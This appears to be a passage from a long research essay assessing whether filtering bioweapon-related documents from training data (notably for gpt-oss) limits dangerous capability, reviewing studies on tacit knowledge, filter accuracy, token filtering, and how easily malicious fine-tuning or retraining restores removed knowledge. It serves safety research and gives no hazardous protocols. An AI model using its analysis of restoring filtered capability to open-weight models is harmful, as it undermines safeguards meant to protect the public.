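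O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search tool directly. This argument was more convincing when models mostly answered one question at a time. An agent that runs hundreds of searches and reads the results saves its user far more work, much as programmers who can write code themselves still benefit a lot from coding agents.

### Neither would matter much

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is a professor at George Mason University who collected oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes. Her book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, is about the challenges of expertise and organisation. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast episode, covers the failures of even well-resourced state programmes and the role of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The argument for this view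 is:

1. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades.
2. Well-funded programmes failed anyway, because they lacked tacit knowledge or could not get their specialists to work together effectively.
3. People acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work, usually alongside someone who already can.
4. A language model supplies text, however its developer trained it, and cannot supply materials or a working team.

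On this view, neither restored documents nor more RL would greatly change who can make a weapon.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the same point about instructions, and describes an enormous gap between having them and carrying them out. In organ building, for example, a manual can explain that a voicer adjusts the mouth of a pipe until it speaks properly, but an apprentice needs years to learn to hear what "properly" means. History also gives the argument some support. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technology after another would make biological weapons easy for amateurs, but tacit knowledge and organisation have remained the main obstacles.

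This view is compatible with either of the others because it concerns what a model's scores mean. Someone could accept that the documents would raise the scores by twenty points and still deny that the improvement would help anyone make a weapon.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify elements of technical success that a language model can put into words. The Norwegian case is good evidence against the claim that nobody can do such work without an apprenticeship. It is weaker evidence about biology, and a single success doesn't show how many others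 tried and failed.

80,000 Hours goes further, titling one section of its interview with Richard Moulange about AI and biological weapons "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". One result Moulange cites there concerns specialised biological tools, which are a different kind of model from gpt-oss, so it bears only indirectly on restoring documents to a language model.

If Brent and McKelvey are right that much of this skill can be put into words, some of it may already be in documents, which strengthens the case for restoring them. In OpenAI's own test, the tuned gpt-oss came close to the experts on Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, which complicates both sides' arguments. The knowledge may be less tacit than people assume, or multiple-choice questions may capture only the part that can be put into words.

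In the press article *Bio hazards*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the separate point that users who need a model's help will not know when it is giving bad advice. The article adds that experts using Anthropic's models wrote better protocols than experts with only the internet, yet every protocol contained critical errors. This seems to count against uplift of any kind, though the documents could still matter if errors are what stop the user, because a model with more accurate stored knowledge might make fewer of them.

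### Whether filtering is worthwhile

To decide whether to filter, a developer needs to know how much the documents add and, just as importantly, how hard it would be for attackers to restore the knowledge. If the documents add a lot, filtering them removes a lot of dangerous capability, but this protects people only as long as attackers cannot put the knowledge back.

| If restoring the documents would | and an attacker with OpenAI's assumed budget | then filtering | and OpenAI's worst-case estimate is |
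|---|---|---|---|
| add a lot | could restore them | stops only weaker attackers | too low |
| add a lot | could not restore them | stops that attacker too | about right for that attacker |
| add little | could or could not restore them | achieves little | about right |

If a small number of documents hold the dangerous facts, a developer can remove them without losing much else, but an attacker also needs to restore only a small number to recover the capability. The attacker may not be able to find them, however. O'Brien and colleagues guess that good training text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert input. They call this a significant obstacle, and it would be for a lone amateur. But the cost is small next to the seven-figure computing budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, so only the need for expertise could be an obstacle for their attacker.

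On EleutherAI's website, O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering resists tampering, but not that it would withstand any amount of good data. They hope this resistance is enough against "data-scarce actors". If the model's weights are open, though, one group with plenty of data, such as the biology start-up in METR's example, can retrain the model and share it with everyone else.

Easy recovery can be useful. The developer of a hosted model may want to withhold virology from the public but provide it to a vetted laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model that can consult a restricted database, which works because filtered models are good at using text they are given. A developer also has to consider how much filtering hinders legitimate scientists. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless tests with their fairly mild filter, but a filter broad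 enough to stop a strong reasoner might hinder scientists much more. If a lack of hands-on skill is what stops attackers, even a small loss to science could outweigh the benefit of filtering.

### Where they disagree

1. What do dangerous tasks demand? If they mostly require many specific facts, missing documents should hurt. If they mostly require planning and finding faults, a model could have every fact and still fail.

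2. What does filtering remove? A filter may eliminate a fact altogether, or only the documents that state it most plainly, leaving the model to piece it together from textbooks and passing mentions.

3. What does returning the text restore? A model that reads the documents after its main training may or may not catch up with one that read them from the start, and the answer depends on how much text, computation and expertise the attacker has.

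4. What can RL add? It may only help a model use what it already knows. It may also lead the model to facts it could not state before, by rewarding long chains of inference or by exposing it to web pages during training.

5. What can search add? A model with a browser can find a fact that someone has stated clearly on a public page. It is less obvious that it can find forty facts scattered over as many papers, or recognise which forty it needs.

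6. Do scores predict real help? A gap of ten points between two models could mean that many more novices succeed, or that they all fail at the same step in the laboratory.

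## How much of a dangerous task is knowledge and how much is reasoning

The worry about the documents missing from gpt-oss depends on a claim that Wallace and colleagues make almost in passing: that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge and owe less to reasoning. Some arithmetic shows what this would mean. Suppose a task needs n separate facts and m steps of reasoning. The model recalls each fact with probability r and gets each step right with probability q, and any one failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the model succeeds with probability

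rⁿ × qᵐ.

With ten facts, three steps and both probabilities at 0.9, an attempt succeeds about 25% of the time. Raising r, the chance of recalling each fact, to 0.95 increases that to 44%, while raising q, the chance of getting each step right, to 0.95 increases it only to 30%. With three facts and ten steps, better reasoning brings the larger gain. Wallace and colleagues are in effect claiming that dangerous tasks need many facts (large n) and few reasoning steps (small m). The formula underestimates success on real tasks, because a person can notice a bad result and try again, but poor recall still makes failure more likely when a task needs many facts.

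Publishing a count of the facts and steps a weapon requires would be hazardous, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, school and university science, and trivia.

### A failed glaze

A potter mixes her usual glaze with a new bag of feldspar, a mineral that helps glaze melt, and finds fine cracks on every mug. The new feldspar contains more sodium than the old one, and sodium makes a glaze shrink more as it cools. A glaze that shrinks more than the clay under it is stretched, and glass cracks easily when stretched.

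Recall is the simplest part to measure. A tester asks the model about one fact at a time, such as whether sodium increases or reduces a glaze's shrinkage, and provides no reference material.

To measure reasoning, the tester supplies the facts and asks what follows from them. For example, the tester might give the model a glaze recipe, the shrinkage each ingredient contributes and the shrinkage of the clay, and ask it to calculate whether the glaze fits. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It classifies a task as retrieval if the model has to do little or nothing to the information after finding it, and as reasoning if the model has to infer, calculate, compare or keep track of something. It treats the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both.

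Synthesis is harder to isolate. The potter asks only why her mugs have started to crack, without mentioning sodium or shrinkage, so the model has to pick out the relevant facts from the thousands it has learned about pottery. A tester can measure this by choosing problems for which the model correctly answers separate questions about each required fact and also finds the solution when given those facts. The synthesis score is the share of these problems that the model solves without being given the facts. A failure on one of them can't come from a missing fact or an inability to do the steps.

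Restoring documents should mainly improve recall, but it could also improve synthesis if the documents put the relevant facts side by side, as a handbook chapter on cracked glazes would.

### Facts that a model has to read

Some facts about the glaze follow from others. A model that knows glass is weak under tension can work out that a glaze which shrinks too much will crack, but it can't work out that one quarry's feldspar gained sodium last March. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls facts like the one about the feldspar "arbitrary" and contrasts them with systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic, which follow from rules. A good enough reasoner can derive systematic facts without a document that states them.

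Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this into a limit on what thinking can do. In their definition, a question about an arbitrary fact has a fixed set of N candidate answers, all equally likely, and the answers to other questions give no clue. Let I be the information about the right answer, in bits, that training left in the model's weights. Then however long the model thinks,

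probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N.

With 1,000 candidates and no information, the model must be wrong at least 90% of the time. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.9% of the time. With five bits of information, the minimum error rate falls to about 40%. Thinking can't raise I, because a model that uses only its own weights has no source of new information. The bound doesn't apply to a model that can search or whose weights change through further training.

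Few real facts are as arbitrary as the definition requires. A model that knows the local geology might narrow 1,000 possible sodium contents down to about 30, which is worth the five bits in the example. Critics of filtering can therefore accept the mathematics and still expect a strong reasoner to recover part of what it never read, but they would have to show that the facts that matter for weapons can also be partly guessed.

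Restoring the documents would not supply every arbitrary fact either. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text will generate false arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in that text. If many facts of some kind appear only once, many others are probably missing, and the model fills the gaps with plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a related bound and observes that models seldom get often-repeated facts, such as Einstein's birthday, wrong. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simulations by Miao and Kearns produced the predicted pattern. If the filtered documents are mostly specialised papers reporting facts found nowhere else, a model trained on all of them would still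 have many such gaps.

### How the usual measurements mislead

The gap between closed-book and open-book scores is the most direct evidence of a missing fact, but it can overstate how much is missing, because a model may store a fact and still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to that fact and asked it to continue or to answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, including two that asked for it in reverse. The best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking first. The shortfall on rare facts was also mostly in recall.

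A filtered model that fails a closed-book question may therefore still have learned the fact from a passing mention. It is hard to say how often this happens with laboratory science. Developers train heavily on Wikipedia, so the 95% figure is probably much too high for specialised papers. Calderon and colleagues also looked for facts that a model had not stored but got right after thinking, which would be a sign of inference. They found relatively few, which is unsurprising because they chose facts that were hard to guess.

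Another problem with open-book tests is that the passage points the model to the relevant topic. A page on sodium and cracked glazes supplies a missing fact and also connects it to the problem. O'Brien's filtered models nearly caught up on the open-book test, which shows that they could use a passage containing the answer. Giving a model a whole pottery handbook would be a fairer test of whether it can find and connect the relevant facts.

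#### Extended thinking

Thinking before answering improves a model's recall as well as its reasoning, so the gain from thinking doesn't measure reasoning alone. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose thinking could be switched on and off, mostly on simple factual questions with no steps to work through, and found that thinking helped throughout. One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Even this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, apparently because the model could do more computation before it had to answer. Most of the remaining benefit came from recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to reach.

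In medicine, thinking step by step can even help more on factual questions than on reasoning questions. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted a small Llama model to work step by step. Its score rose by 8.5 points on questions that mainly needed knowledge and by 4.7 on those that mainly needed reasoning. Wang and colleagues found the more intuitive pattern across 24 benchmarks, several of them mathematical. Step-by-step prompting raised the reasoning scores of 14 out of 16 models but the knowledge scores of only nine. Thinking evidently helps with both knowledge and reasoning, in proportions that depend on the questions.

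Zhao and colleagues compared long thinking with short thinking in 14 models and found that more thinking did not reliably improve factual accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues compared some thinking with none, so the two results need not conflict. Zhao and colleagues accept that switching thinking on can help, but argue that the benefit soon levels off. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest thinking setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. With more thinking, the smaller gpt-oss model's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points, almost entirely because it began to answer questions it had previously declined. Wallace and colleagues ran their larger model at the highest setting throughout, so thinking had probably already recovered most of the knowledge it could from the model's weights.

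#### Model size

Larger models know more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 93 open models on factual questions and found that accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Wang and colleagues found that within a model family, knowledge scores grew fairly steadily with size, while reasoning scores grew less evenly and some small models already did well. If scores on a biology test rise steadily with model size, the test probably relies on recall.

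This is weak evidence on its own, because developers change much else between a small model and a large one. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which covers models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, Llama models recall more than their size would predict, and Gemma and Qwen models recall less. A filtered model might therefore score below the trend for its size because of its family rather than the filtering. The choice of parameter count also matters for models such as gpt-oss, which use only part of their network for each token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* finds that the total number of parameters predicts the factual knowledge of such models better than the number used per token.

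#### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the difference between knowledge and reasoning in a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the right option from a model's internal state just before it answered. On two sets of mostly factual questions, the classifiers did clearly better than chance in the later layers of all three models tested. On a logic set and a mathematics set, they stayed close to chance for two of the models, which suggests that those models had not computed an answer before they began to write. The classifiers did rather better on both sets for the third model, from the Qwen family.

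Another of their internal measures depended largely on how the questions ended. It seemed to put the 24 benchmarks in a meaningful order, but most of that order disappeared when the researchers added the same closing word to every question. The measure did not significantly separate knowledge benchmarks from reasoning ones, with or without the added word. Someone who skipped this check could easily have published the original order as a scale from knowledge to reasoning.

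### What medical and science exams require

Thapa and colleagues sorted the questions in 11 medical and biological benchmarks by whether they mainly test knowledge or reasoning. They trained a classifier on questions that experts had labelled and applied it to the rest. A typical knowledge question requires naming the gene that regulates the hardening of a tooth, while a reasoning question might require diagnosing a newborn from symptoms and scans. They classed only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy, even though researchers often use these benchmarks to show that a model can reason.

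Every general-purpose model tested did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the knowledge questions. For example, o4-mini scored 77.0% on knowledge and 68.9% on reasoning. But knowledge questions are twice as common, so by these figures they account for about 60% of o4-mini's mistakes. A model can also miss a reasoning question because it lacks a fact, so the lower reasoning scores don't show that reasoning is the main obstacle.

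The labels are rough. The classifier agreed with the experts' labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert who independently labelled the same questions agreed 79% of the time. A rule based only on the number of words in the question agreed 72% of the time. So part of the difference between the two groups may be that one consists of long case histories.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) splits up the answers instead of the questions. It used GPT-4o to break a model's thinking into steps and check the facts in each step against medical textbooks, and it measured each step's usefulness by how much it raised the probability of the right answer. On four of five medical benchmarks, a model's accuracy correlated more strongly with the correctness of its facts than with the usefulness of its steps. The correlation between factual correctness and accuracy averaged 0.998 across all five.

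That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main results cover only four trained models, all with 7 billion parameters. The four pairs of averages alone give almost the same correlation, and any two quantities that improve together will correlate strongly across four points.

The more useful result compares two versions of the same model, one of which had been further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, mostly in mathematics and code. After identical medical fine-tuning, the version with this extra training averaged 38.1%, while the ordinary version averaged 52.8%. Skill at mathematical reasoning evidently did not make up for weaker medical knowledge. The researchers suggest that the extra training may also have interfered with what the model learned about medicine, in which case the gap makes reasoning look less useful than it is.

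In one example from the study, the model trained on mathematics got every medical fact right but chose a treatment without considering a safer alternative. The model seems to have failed to synthesize what it knew, so more documents about either drug might not have helped. Counting factual errors would not detect this failure.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, tried to hold the reasoning constant by building 144 pairs of problems that need the same steps but different facts. For example, one pair asks for the pressure of a gas and the acidity of a solution, and both problems require recalling a formula, putting in the numbers and calculating. If thinking improved reasoning in general, it should help with both problems in a pair. In 69 pairs, a thinking model solved something that its non-thinking counterpart had missed, but in 63 of them it improved on only one of the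 two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short problems, thinking mostly helps models to retrieve facts.

Chance could produce much the same result. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen model, it solved 21 problems it had previously missed and missed 20 it had previously solved. Two pairs had gains on both problems, where one would expect fewer than one if the 21 gains had fallen at random among the 288 problems. They found no systematic effect of thinking in this model, so its pattern of gains is weak evidence of what thinking does. Their problems also need only three to five steps, and about 23% of their calls to the models returned no valid answer. The paired design is good, and would be more informative with a model that thinking clearly improves.

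These studies make it plausible that medical and scientific exams depend heavily on knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about whole projects. Exam writers prefer short questions with one right answer, which keeps m small whatever the subject. Planning an experiment over several weeks involves many more decisions, and people would have to make some of them before they know which facts matter.

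### Multiple-choice shortcuts

The format of a test can hide a loss of knowledge. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and gets the others right with probability g by guessing. It then scores

k + (1 − k) × g.

With four options and blind guessing, g is 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology part, so g could be 46% for a model that did this whenever it didn't know the answer. Filtering that removed 20 percentage points of knowledge would then lower the score by 11 points, instead of 15 with blind guessing. A model that had lost all of the knowledge would still score 46%, and a reader who assumed blind guessing would conclude that it knew 28% of the answers. O'Brien's models did much better on questions with such shortcuts than on those without, so the concern also applies in practice.

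Multiple-choice questions also test recognition rather than recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models often could not produce a fact when asked for it in reverse, but could pick it from a list as easily as when asked in the usual direction. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "none of the above". On basic science questions, accuracy fell sharply in all six models, and thinking step by step only partly helped. When they added "none of the above" as an extra wrong option, accuracy changed little. The models seem to have been choosing the option that looked most familiar, though they may also tend to avoid "none of the above".

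In a comparison between documents and RL, a higher score therefore needn't reflect better recall or reasoning. RL on multiple-choice questions could teach a model to exploit the answer options. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but someone has to grade the answers.

### Where the biology tests fall

The biology tests differ in how much of the necessary information they give the model. The table orders some of them from most to least dependent on recall. The order is a judgement based on the tests' design, since nobody has run the single-fact and open-book versions that would measure how much each test depends on recall.

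| Test | What the question supplies | What the model has to add |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | A short question and four options | Usually one or two facts |
| Gryphon Free Response | A question only | Many facts, and the connections between them |
| Virology Capabilities Test | A problem with a laboratory method or experiment | Practical virology, and a diagnosis |
| ProtocolQA | A full protocol with an error, and the failed result | How each step normally works, and which one is wrong |

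The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the most disputed case, because people have treated its scores as a sign of whether filtering works. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting and leave out openly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 questions need images, which leaves 107 for a text-only model. OpenAI used 101 for gpt-oss. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part.

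The experts' low score suggests that the questions depend heavily on particular experience, even though troubleshooting sounds like reasoning. Virologists regularly diagnose failed experiments, so most presumably reason well enough, but they may lack experience with the exact method in the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise describes VCT as a measure of practical virology knowledge. Some of that knowledge is arbitrary in the sense used above, since it records how a particular material behaved when someone tried it.

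After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, where the model has to supply nearly all the information itself. It fell behind on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where the question includes the whole protocol. This counts somewhat against the view that knowledge was the main limit, at least for ordinary laboratory work, because missing facts should have put gpt-oss furthest behind o3 on the first two tests. The evidence isn't decisive, because o3 may also have stored more about how such protocols behave, and because both models had a browser. Asking gpt-oss separately about the facts behind each error it missed would show how many of those failures came from missing knowledge.

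## What filtering removes from a model

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which facts gpt-oss is missing, because OpenAI has not said how much text its filter removed. But other researchers have built their own filters and measured what the resulting models could no longer do.

### How a filter works

A classifier scores every document in the training text for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer removes every document that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the harmful documents but also more ordinary science.

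Researchers describe the result with two numbers. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that really were harmful. They often combine the two into one score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a developer wants to remove the topic of organ building from a collection of one million documents, 1,000 of which are about it.

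| Threshold | Organ documents caught | Organ documents missed | Other documents removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |

Lowering the threshold removes another 40 organ documents, along with about 40,000 unrelated ones. Even at the high threshold, only 9% of the removed documents are about organs, because the subject is rare. The same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that was half organ documents, but its F1 on the full collection is 0.16.

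The 50 missed documents may also matter more than their number suggests, because useful facts tend to be repeated. If a fact appears in 20 documents and the filter misses each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰,

or about 64%. At the low threshold, where the filter misses 1%, it is 18%. Real misses are not independent, since a filter that fails to recognise one copy of a page will fail on every copy. On the other hand, a model may not learn a fact from a single mention.

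### Anthropic's matched pairs

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared several ways of scoring documents for CBRN content. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely a document used names from a list of sensitive terms. Another learned which words and word pairs are typical of harmful text. A third used two language models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did. The last two methods relied on a written description of harmful content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. One trained a small language model on labelled examples, and the other gave the description as instructions to the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

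The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version of it that doesn't refuse answered questions from WMDP, the proxy benchmark for weapons knowledge. The instructed Sonnet sorted these answers best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small trained model came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole training text would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model and tried adding either the list of names or Sonnet as an extra check.

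Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. Training on fewer documents could weaken a model whatever the documents were about, so they drew the filtered set from a larger pool to give both models the same number of documents. In the notation used earlier, each pair measures S(1, 0, 0) − S(0, 0, 0), the effect of the removed documents on a model without incremental RL or search.

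The small trained model was the filter behind the fall in WMDP accuracy mentioned earlier, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues measured the fall against the part of the score above the 25% that guessing gives:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be roughly a quarter to two-fifths. If both models guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

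The filter therefore had little to remove, and the result is hard to extrapolate to a stronger model. A model that knew most of the answers might lose many more points, or it might have learned the same facts from so many sources that the filter hardly affected it.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless tests of natural science, general knowledge, prose and code. Their mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear pattern. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, as one would expect.

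#### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

Adding Sonnet as a second step undid the benefit. The models' CBRN scores rose slightly instead of falling, although Sonnet had done best on the generated documents.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the generated documents were too unlike real ones. A text written to answer one hazardous question is entirely about that hazard, which makes it easy to recognise. A real document may cover a subject in one paragraph among unrelated material, as a parish newsletter might explain how to tune an organ's trumpet stops between the flower rota and the accounts. The researchers also suggest that harm is hard to define in written instructions, and that a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions the instructions leave out.

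The order of the steps may have contributed. If Sonnet reviewed only documents the small model had flagged, it could restore them to the training text but could not catch any the small model had missed. Whatever the cause, a classifier's score on test documents is a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered text and measuring its knowledge.

### Filtering single tokens

Documents with mixed content, such as the parish newsletter, are a problem for any filter that has to keep or remove whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, the most closely related field.

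Their token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents. Their document classifier flagged only 18%, and about half of the text in those was not medical. Filtering by document therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left some medical text in more than half of all documents.

Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical capability, both versions reduced biology capability less than document filtering did.

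#### What the 7,000-fold figure means

The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict that text equally well. The largest model trained with token removal predicted the text only as well as an unfiltered model with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

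The figure of 7,000 is easily mistaken for the cost of an attack. It is so large partly because prediction improves slowly with computation, so that a moderate gap in prediction corresponds to an enormous gap in computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's prediction error is proportional to

C^(−0.05),

where C is the computation used to train it. Then a 7,000-fold difference in computation means an error about 1.56 times as high, and a 30-fold difference means an error about 1.19 times as high. An attacker with a good collection of medical text would not have to repeat the original training 7,000 times to close that gap.

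The exact number is also uncertain, because it presumably depends on extending the trend line beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. They gave each model an amount of text suited to its size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A model trained with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would then have about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest in their main series.

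The trend with size, which held for both kinds of filtering, is better supported. An unfiltered model keeps learning medicine as it trains on more text, while a filtered one has little medical text to learn from.

The filtered models also did worse at answering questions. The largest ones scored close to chance on two medical exams. On open questions about health, token filtering made correct answers 10 to 20 times rarer (Rathi and Radford give both figures), while document filtering reduced them less. The document-filtered model had apparently lost much of the medical meaning of "cold" but kept the everyday one. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it replied that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F.

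For gpt-oss, the figure of 30 is more relevant because OpenAI describes removing whole documents. But it may not hold there, because the larger gpt-oss model has about 65 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments, and a CBRN filter covers a much narrower subject than medicine.

#### Mistakes and late starts

Rathi and Radford also tested how accurate a filter has to be by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a very low threshold for removal and training a larger model on what is left, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything.

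Filtering was also about ten times less effective, by the researchers' measure, when it began only after the first 40% of the training run. The models had evidently learned a fair amount of medicine by then and kept some of it. A developer who filters only the last stages of training should therefore expect much less protection.

#### Refusal training and retraining

A model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognise questions about it, which might make it hard to train the model to refuse them. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

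The researchers think that token filtering makes the task easier because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. In line with this, models trained with token filtering could recognise medical text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse a whole subject, but not to refuse only some parts of it. This matters mainly for hosted models.

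Retraining is the bigger concern for open weights. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. By this measure, document filtering is only slightly harder to reverse than unlearning, which is already known to be fragile.

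Filtering set larger models back further than smaller ones, but larger models needed less retraining to recover, as a proportion of their original training.

### Facts implied by the remaining text

Critics of filtering argue that even a filter that removed every document and stray sentence about a subject could leave evidence from which a model might infer what was missing.

Such inference is easy to confuse with ordinary leakage. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A token filter could have removed those phrases. Inference is harder to prevent because no single passage contains the inferred fact.

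#### The unnamed city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this with the problem in mind, in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction between well-known cities and five places identified only by numbers, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement was enough to identify a place, but together the statements about City 50337 fitted only Paris. When asked to name the five places, the model was right 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also often pick the right local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

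The model seems to have worked out the locations during training. GPT-3.5 without that training essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and did not let it reason in writing.

But GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to match an unfamiliar label to a familiar place. A filtered model would have to work out something it had never read. In another experiment, which comes closer to this, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on single flips of biased coins. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave more weight to 80% than models trained on a 70% coin did. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples. Their answers were still not very accurate.

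A model can therefore recover a number that nobody stated if the remaining text contains enough evidence to determine it. It is unknown how often this is true for the documents a CBRN filter removes, and it cannot be true for facts that are arbitrary in the sense used earlier.

Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. Their training sets contained only relevant hints, thousands for each unnamed place, whereas hints in ordinary training text would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. But they note that the greater variety of ordinary text could help.

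#### Whether larger models infer more

Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. They drew no firm conclusion about the effect of model size, because OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently.

Later research is mixed, partly because it covers different abilities. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, distinguishes two of them. One is inferring a hidden pattern from many examples, as with the unnamed city. The other is chaining facts the model already has, such as naming, without writing down intermediate steps, the writer who won the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born.

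Newer models have become better at chaining facts, though progress has not been steady. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions that require chaining and made them answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right when the question linked two facts and 34% when it linked three. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, which was better than its successor, Opus 4.5. But a model can only chain facts it has learned, and a filter is meant to keep it from learning them.

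Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied a case closer to that of a model with gaps in its knowledge. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and they already knew the other. A filtered model that learned one isolated fact might therefore connect it to its general scientific knowledge quite easily, while two isolated facts might remain unconnected. As in Greenblatt's test, the models could not write out their steps, which would probably have helped.

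Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that size alone does not make models better at inference, in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, so that closely related creatures shared more properties. During further pretraining, they mixed sentences about the creatures into ordinary text and taught the model an extra property for only one creature in a closely related pair. They then tested whether, for the other creature in the pair, the model assigned a higher probability to that property than to properties taught for more distant creatures. People make the same kind of inference when they hear something about robins and assume it holds for sparrows.

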